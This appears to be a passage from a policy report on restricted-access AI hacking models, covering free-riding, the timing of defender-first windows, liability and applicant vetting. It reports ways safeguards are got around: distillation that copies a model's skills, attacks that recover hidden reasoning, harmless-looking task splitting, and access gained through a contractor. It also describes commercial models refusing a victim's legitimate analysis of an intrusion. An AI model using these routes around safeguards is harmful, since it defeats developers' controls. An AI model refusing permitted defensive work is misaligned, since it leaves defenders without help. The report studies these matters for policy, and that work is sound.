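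The Fable 5 allegation matters for restricted access because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. A company never approved for Mythos might copy some of Mythos's skills from Fable's answers. But Fable's filters block many requests about hacking, and the agencies say the skills Moonshot copied from American models include mathematics and software engineering. Nobody has shown that a vetted customer copied Mythos, or that a copy of Fable can match Mythos's hacking skills.

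OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out that a model trained on another model's programming answers, even harmless ones, may pick up abilities that also help with attacks. The copy does not inherit the safeguards that surround the original. If the copier then publishes the weights, no developer can withdraw them.

OpenAI tested whether hiding a model's reasoning limits what a copy can learn. It trained two versions of the same student model on another model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One was trained on the exact reasoning, and the other only on what customers normally see, including the final answers and summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the highest level of computing that OpenAI tested, and the other version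 did better at lower levels.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit how much hacking ability a copy acquires. The mixed results give that only modest support, and anyone who can buy the model's answers can still train on them. The protection has improved in OpenAI's own tests, where one kind of attack recovered hidden reasoning 54% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra.

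Anthropic said in its letter that copying turns American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". This is a complaint about free-riding on research, since the copier gets a better model without paying to develop it. Music Business Worldwide notes that music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

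Copying also affects free-riding on safety, because a deployer that pays for checks benefits less from them if outsiders can learn the same skills from a model on general sale. Cloud platforms add a weakest-link problem, because a partner that hosts a developer's model may protect it less well than the developer does on its own service. OpenAI has said that it still needs to give partner-hosted versions of its models the same protections as its own tools.

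Developers can spot copying more easily by comparing what they see, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about it. Anthropic believes American antitrust rules make this harder, and it asked Congress to help in its June letter.

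## Benefits that reach organisations without access

Companies that never applied for access to a restricted programme can benefit from it without any leak, because patches for shared software, such as the one for OpenBSD, protect them too. Whether those companies are free-riding depends on what they would otherwise have done, and on who does the work between finding a vulnerability and patching it.

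### When a free repair is free-riding

A small hospital that installs a patch for OpenBSD pays nothing for finding or fixing the flaw. It has no staff who could have done either, so nobody loses anything when it relies on others. Project Glasswing exists to protect such organisations. Anthropic explains that repairs to its partners' code reduce the risk for the billions of people who use it.

The case is different for a large software company that builds the same code into its products and employs hundreds of engineers, but waits for somebody else to fix it. The company would do some of the work itself if it bore all the losses from an attack, but it bears only some of them, so the code stays faulty for longer.

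Sharma (2023) argues in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* that this behaviour is the root of the security problem in open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, copy and use. Sharma points out that any number of companies can share the code, but the volunteers who maintain it have limited time, and an hour spent on one bug report can't be spent on another. A company that relies on the code and never helps to maintain it uses up the volunteers' time.

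Some of these companies would contribute if enough others did, because they could then be sure of a return on their money. A large first contribution can persuade them to contribute too. Others never contribute, because they expect a company such as Google, which has more to lose, to keep the software safe. A well-funded programme like Glasswing could give them another reason not to contribute, though its published figures don't show whether anyone has cut back their own work since it began.

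Outsiders also have to install a patch to benefit from it. A patch can lead attackers to the flaw it fixes, so a company that doesn't install it may be in more danger after its release than before. Sharma points to organisations that were slow to install free patches for Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that attackers began to exploit as soon as it became public in December 2021.

Some of what members do with the model does not benefit outsiders. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which helped the bank and its customer but did not fix anything that other banks use.

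### What Project Glasswing found

On 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic said its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The partners supplied those counts, and Anthropic withheld the details until patches were widely in place, so outsiders couldn't check the total. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of the serious flaws and 1,600 lesser bugs.

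Mozilla reported that it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, a figure Anthropic repeats. That is more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, though the better model may not explain the whole increase, since Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Anyone who updates Firefox gets all 271 fixes without needing access to Mythos.

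Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself, using its models. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the results, and Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, preserves some of the totals from May.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | Anthropic's models |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 | Outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few early cases |
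| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) | The same reviewers |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | Anthropic's count |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Anthropic's count of maintainers' fixes |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% | Calculated from the two rows above |

The two confirmation rates aren't quite comparable, because the reviewers in May looked only at flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Both rates also include some findings of little practical value. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a confirmed finding may duplicate a known bug or be one the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Anthropic also reported some findings twice, and its November report totals were lower than October's after it removed the duplicates.

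Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked the records about five months into the programme. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its summary page. The ledger also held 247 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Garrity still regards Claude as a valuable tool for finding flaws, but he objects that the published records don't agree with one another.

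Garrity also found that the models overrate severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In May, the outside reviewers had upheld 62.4% of the high and critical ratings they checked. Overrating makes it harder for maintainers with little time to decide what to repair first, because nearly everything on their list is marked urgent.

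The ledger at least makes the claims harder to alter later. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from a full written description. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and see whether the text has changed. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data looked wrong and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. The hashes address only part of that complaint, because an unchanged description can still describe a trivial bug.

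### Reports arrive faster than repairs

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about 3 a day. The number of flaws that maintainers knew about but hadn't yet patched rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Timing explains part of this gap. Security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and that deadline had not yet passed for many of the newest reports. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. But it concedes that the number is also low because its reports add to the load on maintainers who were already overworked. Some have asked it to send reports more slowly. Maintainers also face a flood of worthless AI-generated bug reports from other people.

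Anthropic says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it understates the wait for the rest.

Companies can fix flaws much more easily in code they own. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could change their own programs without asking anyone, while a flaw in an open-source library has to be disclosed privately and then wait for a volunteer to fix it. But Allison Sagraves, formerly chief data officer of M&T Bank, told GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers, that most institutions have built nothing to handle the volume of flaws and have no one clearly responsible for how fast they get fixed.

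Delay also wastes some of the search. Garrity counted 18 published findings that somebody had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

### Who pays for checking and repair

Finding software flaws has become cheap. According to Anthropic figures cited by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, a scan of the entire OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, at a few hundred dollars each. Until recently, companies paid outside researchers much more than that for a single serious flaw.

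Models can write patches too, but people still have to check them. The same analysis describes a test in which Team Atlanta, winner of a US government competition in automated security, asked each of ten combinations of AI models and coding tools to repair 63 real crashes. The best combinations correctly repaired about 71% of them. Around 20% of their patches passed every automated test but were still wrong. For example, a patch might enlarge a block of memory so that data no longer overflowed it, but leave the faulty calculation that caused the overflow. The researchers had to read all 630 patches to find such mistakes.

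Several parties do or pay for this human work. Anthropic has hired six outside security firms to check findings and write reports. It also supports Alpha-Omega, a project that helps open-source maintainers sort through bug reports. Anthropic's partners check and repair their own code at their own expense. For most shared code, though, the maintainers make the repairs, and many of them are volunteers.

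Maintainers often check the reports as well. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, or 63%, had gone to them without an outside firm's review. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports, but the company also sends them without being asked. In April, it warned that it might have to relax its requirements for human review.

How much work this shifts to maintainers depends on how many of the findings are real. If 94% are, as the reviewers' figures suggest, a prior check spares a maintainer only 6 false alarms in every 100 reports and leaves 94 flaws to consider. But according to Garrity, Mythos produced five findings for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. At that rate, a prior check would spare the maintainers most of the work. Five reports are too few to outweigh thousands, but they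 show that the average may not hold for a well-maintained project.

Because repairers are scarce, companies with access to Mythos can be free-riders too. Such a company can find a hundred flaws in a shared library in an afternoon and report them to the volunteers who maintain it. If the volunteers can repair only three a month, the hundredth report makes nobody safer, but lending them an engineer for a month might. A company that sends reports and leaves all the repairs to volunteers relies on their work much as a company without access that does nothing does. A company that repairs its own copy and withholds the patch is worse, because it leaves everyone else exposed to a flaw it knows about.

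The Internet Governance Project argues that Glasswing's most valuable resource is its members' knowledge of their own code. Apple, for instance, can judge a change to macOS better than any outsider. This is a reason to give access to the organisations that maintain important software. It is a weaker reason to admit a company that uses a lot of shared code but maintains none of it, unless the company also pays for repairs.

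### The chance that defenders finish in time

A defender-first window helps only if defenders complete their repairs before attackers get a similar model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates how likely that is. In this analysis, the developer gives chosen defenders the model on day 0 and releases it to everyone on day t. Defenders finish their protections at an average rate m, and attackers find an adequate substitute at an average rate s. The substitute might be a rival's model, a stolen copy or access bought through a middleman.

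The calculation assumes that both rates are constant and that the two sides' progress is independent. The probability that defenders are still working at time x is then e<sup>−mx</sup>, and the probability that attackers are still without a substitute is e<sup>−sx</sup>. In the next short interval, dx, unfinished defenders have a probability m × dx of finishing. The product of these three terms is the probability that defenders finish at that moment and ahead of the attackers. Adding it up over every moment from 0 to t gives

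m/(m + s) × (1 − e<sup>−(m + s)t</sup>)

The first part is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders need 60 days on average, attackers need 180 and the window lasts 90. Then m is 1/60, s is 1/180 and m + s is 1/45. The first part is 0.75 and the second is 1 − e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 0.86, so defenders finish in time in about 65% of cases. Attackers finish first in about 22%, and in the remaining 14% neither side has finished when the model goes on general release.

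| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | 90-day window | 180-day window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 180 days | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| 30 days | 180 days | 83% | 86% | 86% |
| 180 days | 180 days | 32% | 43% | 50% |
| 60 days | 60 days | 48% | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, doubling the window raises the chance of success by 9 percentage points, while halving the time that defenders need raises it by 18. If these averages are even roughly right, a developer would do more good by paying for repairs than by keeping the model private for another three months.

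The constant rates are a simplification. They imply that a defender who started yesterday is as likely to finish today as one who has been working for weeks, although a real patch has to be written, tested and installed. If defenders always took exactly 60 days, they would succeed in the 72% of cases where attackers had found nothing by then. If they always took 100 days, a 90-day window would be useless.

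No one has measured either rate for Mythos. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind comparable closed ones. An average of 180 days for attackers is in that range, but a criminal still has to get a model working after its release. For example, Moonshot recommended running its open-weight Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which few small criminal groups or small hospitals have.

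### When restriction delays defenders more than attackers

A restricted-access programme excludes defenders as well as attackers, and some defenders are less able to find substitutes. A state intelligence agency may steal a model or buy access under a false name, but a town's water company probably won't do either.

In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for the restricted model after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43. After a year of restriction, about 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. A general release at that point would give access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. Commey shows that, under these assumptions, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

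An incident in July shows how safeguards can delay a defender. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. Hugging Face had the skill and the computers to switch, but a smaller victim might not have.

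This doesn't mean that developers should release everything. A third group, whom Commey calls opportunistic attackers, would never bother to steal a model or evade an identity check. Restriction keeps the capability from nearly all of them, while a general release would give it to them at once. A release can also mostly help sophisticated attackers if defenders find substitutes much faster than those attackers do, as might happen when many approved suppliers will serve the defenders.

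Commey compares permanent restriction with three alternatives: a defender-first window that ends in open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and open release with few safeguards. In the baseline case, a window of 1.72 years performs slightly better than the other options, but that length is close to the two-year limit Commey set, and none of the inputs was measured. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, open release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the window in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and open release with few safeguards in 6.8%. These are shares of the cases tested, not probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, permanent restriction was best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as open release with safeguards.

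### How one model reaches 168 days

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a developer should give defenders exclusive use of a new model. It treats the problem as a race between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or reverse-engineer a patch that the defender has shipped. Each side attempts one step a week, and most steps have a chance of success that depends on the AI model that side is using.

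Under the paper's estimates, a defender using Mythos Preview needs about 10 weeks on average to ship a patch for a single flaw. An attacker with the same model needs about 7 weeks to produce a working exploit, and an attacker with only Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12. The attacker usually finishes first when both sides have Mythos Preview, but the defender has a better chance when the attacker is one generation behind.

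Improving the model for both sides therefore does little good. When both sides move from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the simulation rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender ends up only slightly better off. A temporary head start for the defender brings the frequency back down to 0.27. The best head start is 24 rounds (168 days) when the two sides compete over two flaws and 12 rounds (84 days) when they compete over one.

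The precise figure depends heavily on inputs that the researchers had to choose or estimate. They took how quickly users install patches from an industry report, in which the software sector takes an average of about 63 days to deal with a flaw. They had no direct measurements of how often a model succeeds at each step in a week, so they asked five versions of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, to estimate the rates from published test results.

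Landolt and colleagues had no public source for the cost of delay. They set it at 0.05 a week, where 1 is the damage from one week's attack on a completely unpatched flaw. They picked this value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the whole period studied. A higher value shortens the window, so another equally defensible choice would have produced a different number of days.

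The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 168 days. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the researchers randomly varied the estimated success rates 150 times, using the version with one flaw. A head start was the best policy in 95% of these trials, and the middle 80% of the recommended windows ran from 9 to 15 weeks. For earlier model upgrades, a head start was best in 80% to 87% of trials. The results were most sensitive to how quickly defenders could write and test patches, which fits the backlog in Anthropic's figures.

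Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April, so 168 days would have ended on 22 September. Six weeks after that date, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported in open-source projects. In the simulation, the defender faces at most three flaws at a time, whereas these maintainers had thousands between them. The best window doubled when the number of flaws rose from one to two, but the paper does not show whether it would keep growing at that pace.

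### Liability during the window

Early access gives an organisation time to repair its software, but the organisation may not use that time well if other people would bear the cost of a breach. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies how much of that cost the law should make the organisation pay. In the paper, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw to cause a breach.

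Gans finds that holding the bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than holding it liable for all of it, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly will hurry to find one first.

In an invented example, a breach would cause $10 million in damage, and a bank could cut its probability by 5 percentage points by spending an extra $300,000 on searching and repair. If the bank had to pay for half the damage, this work would save it $250,000 on average, so it wouldn't do it. The attacker could then take his time, and the chance of a breach would be 10%. If the bank had to pay for all the damage, the work would save it $500,000 on average, so it would do it. But the attacker would expect this and hurry, raising the chance of a breach to 13% without the extra work and 8% with it. The bank would still gain from the work, but the expected damage would be only $200,000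 lower than under partial liability, which is less than the $300,000 spent.

A longer window weakens this objection to full liability, because the bank can make repairs while the attacker is still shut out. If the attacker in the example couldn't speed up, the same $300,000 would cut the chance of a breach from 10% to 5% and save $500,000. Gans finds that, when the bank's initial exposure is small, the best level of liability does not fall as the window lengthens, and full liability is best if the window is long enough.

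But a long window keeps the model from everyone else who could use it. When general access is very valuable, the best policy may combine a short window with partial liability. If the model becomes a better search tool for both sides, staged access is the best choice in more situations, though the window need not be longer.

This reasoning suits a bank that repairs its own code and can afford to pay damages, but it is harder to apply to a shared software library. A volunteer who became liable for every attack on the library might stop maintaining it. A court could instead make each company that uses the library pay for the harm to its own customers. Each company would then have a stronger reason to want a repair, but could still hope that another would pay for it.

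### Leaks and the defenders outside

Gans models a single bank defending itself, and *The Oracle's Gambit* uses one defender to represent all defenders, so neither can show what happens when some defenders have access and others don't. *The Oracle's Gambit* also assumes that the attacker stays on the older model until the window closes, which rules out a rival developer catching up or someone stealing a login. Commey includes substitutes but leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders and any substitutes that excluded defenders find during the window.

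Commey's formula can easily include leaks if their timing is also random and independent, because the rates of separate routes add up. If each of a programme's 200 members leaked the model to attackers once a century on average, together they would leak it about once every six months. In the example with a 90-day window, this would cut the defenders' chance of finishing in time from 65% to 55%.

That calculation treats every leak as permanent. City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain’s banking industry* also recounts how people on the private forum reached Mythos through a contractor. They could use the model but didn't have a copy of its weights, and a developer can close such a route once it finds it. The calculation still shows why a developer can't judge a programme's safety from the quality of a typical member, because each new member adds a small risk and has to bring enough extra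 repair work to justify it.

The 65% also describes only one representative defender. If 200 organisations each need 60 days on average, about 45 of them will still be unfinished on day 90, even if no attacker has found a substitute by then. Commey therefore recommends tying a general release to progress, such as tested patches and the amount of shared software covered, rather than to a date. A developer that follows this advice has to decide whose progress to count. It can track its members' progress more easily than it can check whether a water company without access has installed the members' patches.

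Even perfect repairs to shared software do not fix flaws in an excluded organisation's own systems. A regional bank without access to Mythos can install every patch that Glasswing's members produce, but nobody in the programme is searching the bank's own payment system. The bank can search it with a weaker model on general sale, which Anthropic says can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. When attackers get a model as good as Mythos, they could find the flaws that remain, and the head start will not have helped the bank to fix them.

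## What vetting changes

Every organisation in a restricted programme might leak the model, so it matters whom the developer admits. Vetting means checking an applicant's identity, purpose and security before granting access. It reduces adverse selection by keeping out some of the attackers who apply to get a hacking tool.

Vetting alone does little to change how much care a deployer takes after admission. In the earlier example of ten deployers sharing a model, checks on end users cost each deployer $200,000 and saved it only $100,000. If the developer vets all ten and finds them honest, those figures stay the same, so no deployer buys the checks. Vetting can favour applicants that are careful by habit, but it gives careless ones no reason to improve.

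Vetting gives the developer someone to hold responsible. OpenAI's terms for business customers in its cyber programme make each customer responsible for all activity on its approved credentials. If someone uses those credentials in breach of the terms and OpenAI has to pay a third party, the customer must reimburse OpenAI, without the usual limit on the customer's liability. Like the fine that Varian recommends, this encourages care only if the customer could pay and someone is likely to trace the harm back to the customer.

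### What each check can establish

A passport shows who an applicant is, but not what they intend to do. Checking an organisation reveals even less about the people in it. When OpenAI began verifying business customers in 2025, an analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) noted that the process focused on organisations, not individual users.

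A work email address is some evidence of where an applicant works. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Even an applicant's real employer may not have agreed to the work. *After the Award* (2026), a study of programmes that offer academics free AI access, uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between a developer's grant of access to a researcher and the university's permission to do the research.

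Purpose is harder to verify because anyone can invent one. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes stricter checks for riskier tools. For the riskiest, a reviewer would read grant documents and might contact a second person at the institution who knows the project. A liar would then need forged papers or an accomplice. But someone who gets access for an honest project can still use it for something else later.

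Only the owner of a computer system, or someone acting for the owner, can authorise an attack on it. The confirmation that Anthropic requires from in-house testing teams is a promise about future tests, so Anthropic can't verify it when reviewing the application.

A developer can see part of an applicant's security. Anthropic's system keeps a customer's workspace inactive until settings such as those for access keys meet Anthropic's requirements. Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it meets other conditions, such as staff background checks.

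### Ten thousand applicants

In an invented example, a programme receives 10,000 applications, 1% of them from attackers. Its checks catch 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest applicants. The programme therefore admits 10 of the 100 attackers and refuses 495 of the 9,900 honest applicants.

The checks cut the share of attackers from 1 in 100 among applicants to about 1 in 940 among members. But honest applicants are so much more common than attackers that they still make up about 85% of those refused, so a developer that assumed a refused applicant had bad intent would usually be wrong.

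The rarer attackers are among applicants, the more honest applicants the checks refuse for each attacker they stop. Here they refuse 5.5. If only 0.1% of applicants were attackers, they would refuse more than 55.

Now suppose the developer also requires professional accreditation and a long public record, and so catches 98% of the attackers. Established organisations usually have these credentials, but small firms and independent researchers often don't.

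| | Ordinary checks | Stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers admitted, out of 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Established organisations refused, out of 6,600 | 165 (2.5%) | 330 (5%) |
| Small firms and independent researchers refused, out of 3,300 | 330 (10%) | 1,155 (35%) |
| All honest applicants refused, out of 9,900 | 495 (5%) | 1,485 (15%) |

The stricter checks stop eight more attackers and refuse 990 more honest applicants, 825 of them small firms or independent researchers. That is about 124 extra refusals for each extra attacker stopped, so the stricter checks are worthwhile if admitting one attacker does more than 124 times as much harm as refusing one honest applicant. This may be true of a model that could help shut down a power grid, but it is less likely for one that only confirms suspected bugs. Developers therefore have good reason to set different checks for different tiers.

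Carter and Butchello's interviewees also worried that measures of legitimacy often favour well-funded, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge the evidence.

Repeated applications, which Anthropic allows, also weaken vetting. If the checks had an independent 90% chance of catching an attacker on each attempt, 41 of the 100 attackers would gain access within five attempts. A developer that compares new applications with old ones should catch more of them, though an attacker can reapply under another name.

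### The argument for verified-user permissions

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that safety systems should check people as well as requests. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A request alone often doesn't reveal whether the user intends harm.
2. Verified facts about the user, such as an employer, are informative and hard to fake.
3. A user's permissions should therefore depend on those facts.

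Wybitul supports the first premise with the example of a user asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone who wants to modify a virus to escape the immune system and has split that task into innocent-looking questions. The problem is worse for AI models trained specifically on biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that these models don't represent intent and can't refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model.

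The premise is convincing for a single request but weaker for an account's whole history. Two hundred questions that move steadily towards a more dangerous virus reveal much more than one question about antibodies.

The second premise is also partly right. Confirmation from an employer is much harder to fake than a claim in a prompt that the user is a doctor, but it is only indirect evidence of purpose. In the screening example, passing the ordinary checks cuts the chance that an applicant is an attacker from 1% to about 0.1%. The evidence also covers only the account holder, not a thief who takes over the account. One member of the forum group that reached Mythos Preview worked for an Anthropic contractor, so that person would probably have passed an employment check.

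Wybitul proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and comparing each category with the user's credentials. Everyday programming would need no credential, while advanced virology might need confirmation from a recognised research institution. The system would refuse clearly harmful requests whatever the user's credentials. In borderline cases it would continue the answer but keep extra records for later review.

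Wybitul expects vetting to stop unverified users from splitting up a harmful task, because each part would need a credential. That works only if the parts still look risky. Trajectory Labs' testers gave Fable 5.1 harmless-looking pieces, and Wybitul's system might treat these as everyday programming and allow them without a credential.

The paper also suggests a more reliable way to recognise risky answers. During training, developers would direct specialist knowledge, such as virology, into a small module inside the model. Whenever the model used that module, the system would check the user's credentials. This could avoid the need for a separate filter weaker than the model it monitors, but Wybitul presents the idea as theoretical and says it still needs testing in large models.

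The conclusion also depends on whether wrongful refusals do more harm than the prevented attacks would have done. If they do, even informative credentials may be a bad basis for permissions. Wybitul acknowledges problems with privacy, unequal access and false alarms, and leaves the choice of verification levels to future work. The argument is a good reason to use credentials as one safeguard, but not to expect them to "solve" the problem. Google DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, likewise combines access restrictions with monitoring. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside other safeguards.

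### Customer checks in banking

Banks have been vetting customers for much longer. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering, under which banks verify their customers and monitor payments. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites direct costs of $200 billion to $400 billion a year. It also cites estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit money.

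Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) finds that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered, but describes the data as poorly validated. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind that ratio, about $3 billion intercepted a year and more than $300 billion spent on compliance.

These ratios leave out crime that the checks deter. If every criminal expected a bank to catch him, none would try to use it and the bank would intercept nothing. For the same reason, the number of attackers an AI developer refuses is a poor measure of its vetting.

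Fracassi and colleagues tried to measure the effect on crime directly by comparing countries under FATF evaluation with countries that were not. They could do this because FATF evaluates each country about once every ten years, on a schedule set at the start of each round, and countries make more than 85% of their improvements during the three-year assessment period.

Detection of money laundering and enforcement against it rose by 31% in the evaluated countries. The researchers found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over four years. They caution that the crime data are noisy and the period may be too short. Stricter rules might also reduce crime while helping the police detect more of it, in which case recorded crime would not show the reduction.

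Cross-border trade fell by 3.7% in the four years after an evaluation, but it fell less in countries whose rules became more like their trading partners'. Foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%. Fracassi and colleagues also cite research showing that strict American rules shifted lending from smaller banks to larger ones. Small security firms could similarly lose business to large ones if AI vetting is expensive.

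Another study they cite suggests that banks relax their checks when profits decline. This fits Klein and Murphy's theory that a dealer behaves well when it has profits to protect. Requiring deployers to vet customers doesn't guarantee that they will keep doing it well.

The comparison with banking has limits. One attacker with a powerful hacking tool might do more damage than thousands of money launderers, which would justify spending more on vetting each applicant. But an attacker who fails the checks may be able to download an open-weight model that is capable enough, in which case the spending would prevent little harm.

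### Relying on another party's vetting

A deployer may skip checks on its end users because the developer has already approved the deployer. Suppose a security firm has 1,000 customers and 10 of them are attackers. Approving the firm stops none of the 10, because the developer never examined the firm's customers. If the firm skips its own checks, it has either misunderstood what the approval covers or knowingly left others to bear the risk, which is moral hazard. Neither is free-riding on the developer's vetting, because that vetting can't replace the firm's own.

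Anthropic's separate approval for customer services and OpenAI's ban on sharing access limit this problem, but people inside an approved organisation can still be confused about who does the vetting. Anthropic lets members of its higher tiers add people without a new application if those people belong to the team named in the original one and meet the security requirements. The employer is usually better placed to vet them, but it has to realise that Anthropic hasn't already done so.

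Free-riding is more plausible between developers, because they ask similar questions about the same applicants. One developer might spend $500 on a thorough review of each applicant, while a second spends $20 confirming that the first approved them. Anthropic published the names of its Glasswing launch partners, so a rival could use that list for free. The first developer may keep doing thorough reviews anyway, because it needs them to protect its own programme. The danger is greater if each developer waits for the other to review an applicant first. Neither Anthropic's list of accepted evidence nor OpenAI's published factors includes a rival's approval.

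*Recommendation 17*, a FATF standard reproduced by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, allows banks to rely on each other's customer checks under certain conditions. The relying bank must obtain the necessary information immediately and ensure it can get copies of the documents on request. It must also satisfy itself that the other institution is supervised and has proper checks. The relying bank keeps ultimate responsibility for the customer checks.

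The UK's 2007 rules, *Part 2 Customer Due Diligence*, which have since been replaced, also required consent from the party whose check was being relied on. A party that can refuse consent can ask for payment, so it need not subsidise a rival's vetting. The relying bank remains liable for failures in the original check, so it has a reason to care whether that check was any good. AI developers could adopt the consent and liability rules by contract. Supervision would be harder to copy, because developers mostly write and apply their own entry rules.

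### Shared and independent vetting

Developers could also share the cost of vetting. If three of them each reviewed the same 10,000 applicants at $300 apiece, they would spend $9 million in total, while a joint body could review them once for $3 million. Like Buchanan's club, the joint body could prevent free-riding by giving its results only to developers that paid.

Sharing a check also changes who suffers from its mistakes. Suppose two developers each use the ordinary checks from the screening example, every applicant applies to both, and the two developers' checks make unrelated errors. Then 19 of the 100 attackers would get into at least one programme, and both developers would reject about 25 of the 9,900 honest applicants. With one shared check, 10 attackers would get in, though each would have access to both models, and both developers would reject 495 honest applicants.

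In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, an applicant reports passing the identity check but still being unable to join, and says support staff couldn't find out why. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but if both companies had used a shared system with the same fault, that person would have been shut out of both programmes.

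Proposals differ on who should do the vetting. Wybitul suggests companies that already verify identities. Carter and Butchello favour platforms that host several biological tools and vet users for all of them, perhaps drawing on an existing community such as researchers with the same funder. Such platforms would help academic developers who lack the staff or legal support to run their own checks. But they would be expensive to build and maintain, and foreign scientists might struggle to use one run by the US government. Some scientists might also hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could bring funding cuts or intimidation.

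Toh and Jain want regulators or other independent bodies to administer access. They consider developers' own decisions fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse. They therefore recommend independent certification and propose that an international standards body publish the criteria and the evidence required.

Four employees of Comcast, an American communications company, make a related proposal for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, calling for public rules on who is eligible for advanced access, in what order organisations receive it and what happens to those that misuse it. They argue that no single developer knows all the technology that critical infrastructure depends on, so private selection can leave whole sectors unprotected. Comcast might qualify under such rules, so its employees have an interest in the outcome. They accept that the scheme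 would cost both developers and infrastructure operators money, and suggest that governments may need to help.

The proposal would also require members to share lessons promptly and coordinate with their peers. These requirements come closer to addressing free-riding than identity checks do, but someone would still have to check that members met them after joining.

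## What access controls, monitoring and the threat of removal change

A developer that keeps monitoring deployers after they join can remove the careless ones. As with Klein and Murphy's dealers, the threat of removal can make a deployer careful, but only if the deployer values its access highly and is likely to lose its own access if it is careless.

### When care pays for itself

A deployer that looks only at its own profit will pay for a precaution if

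p × V ≥ C

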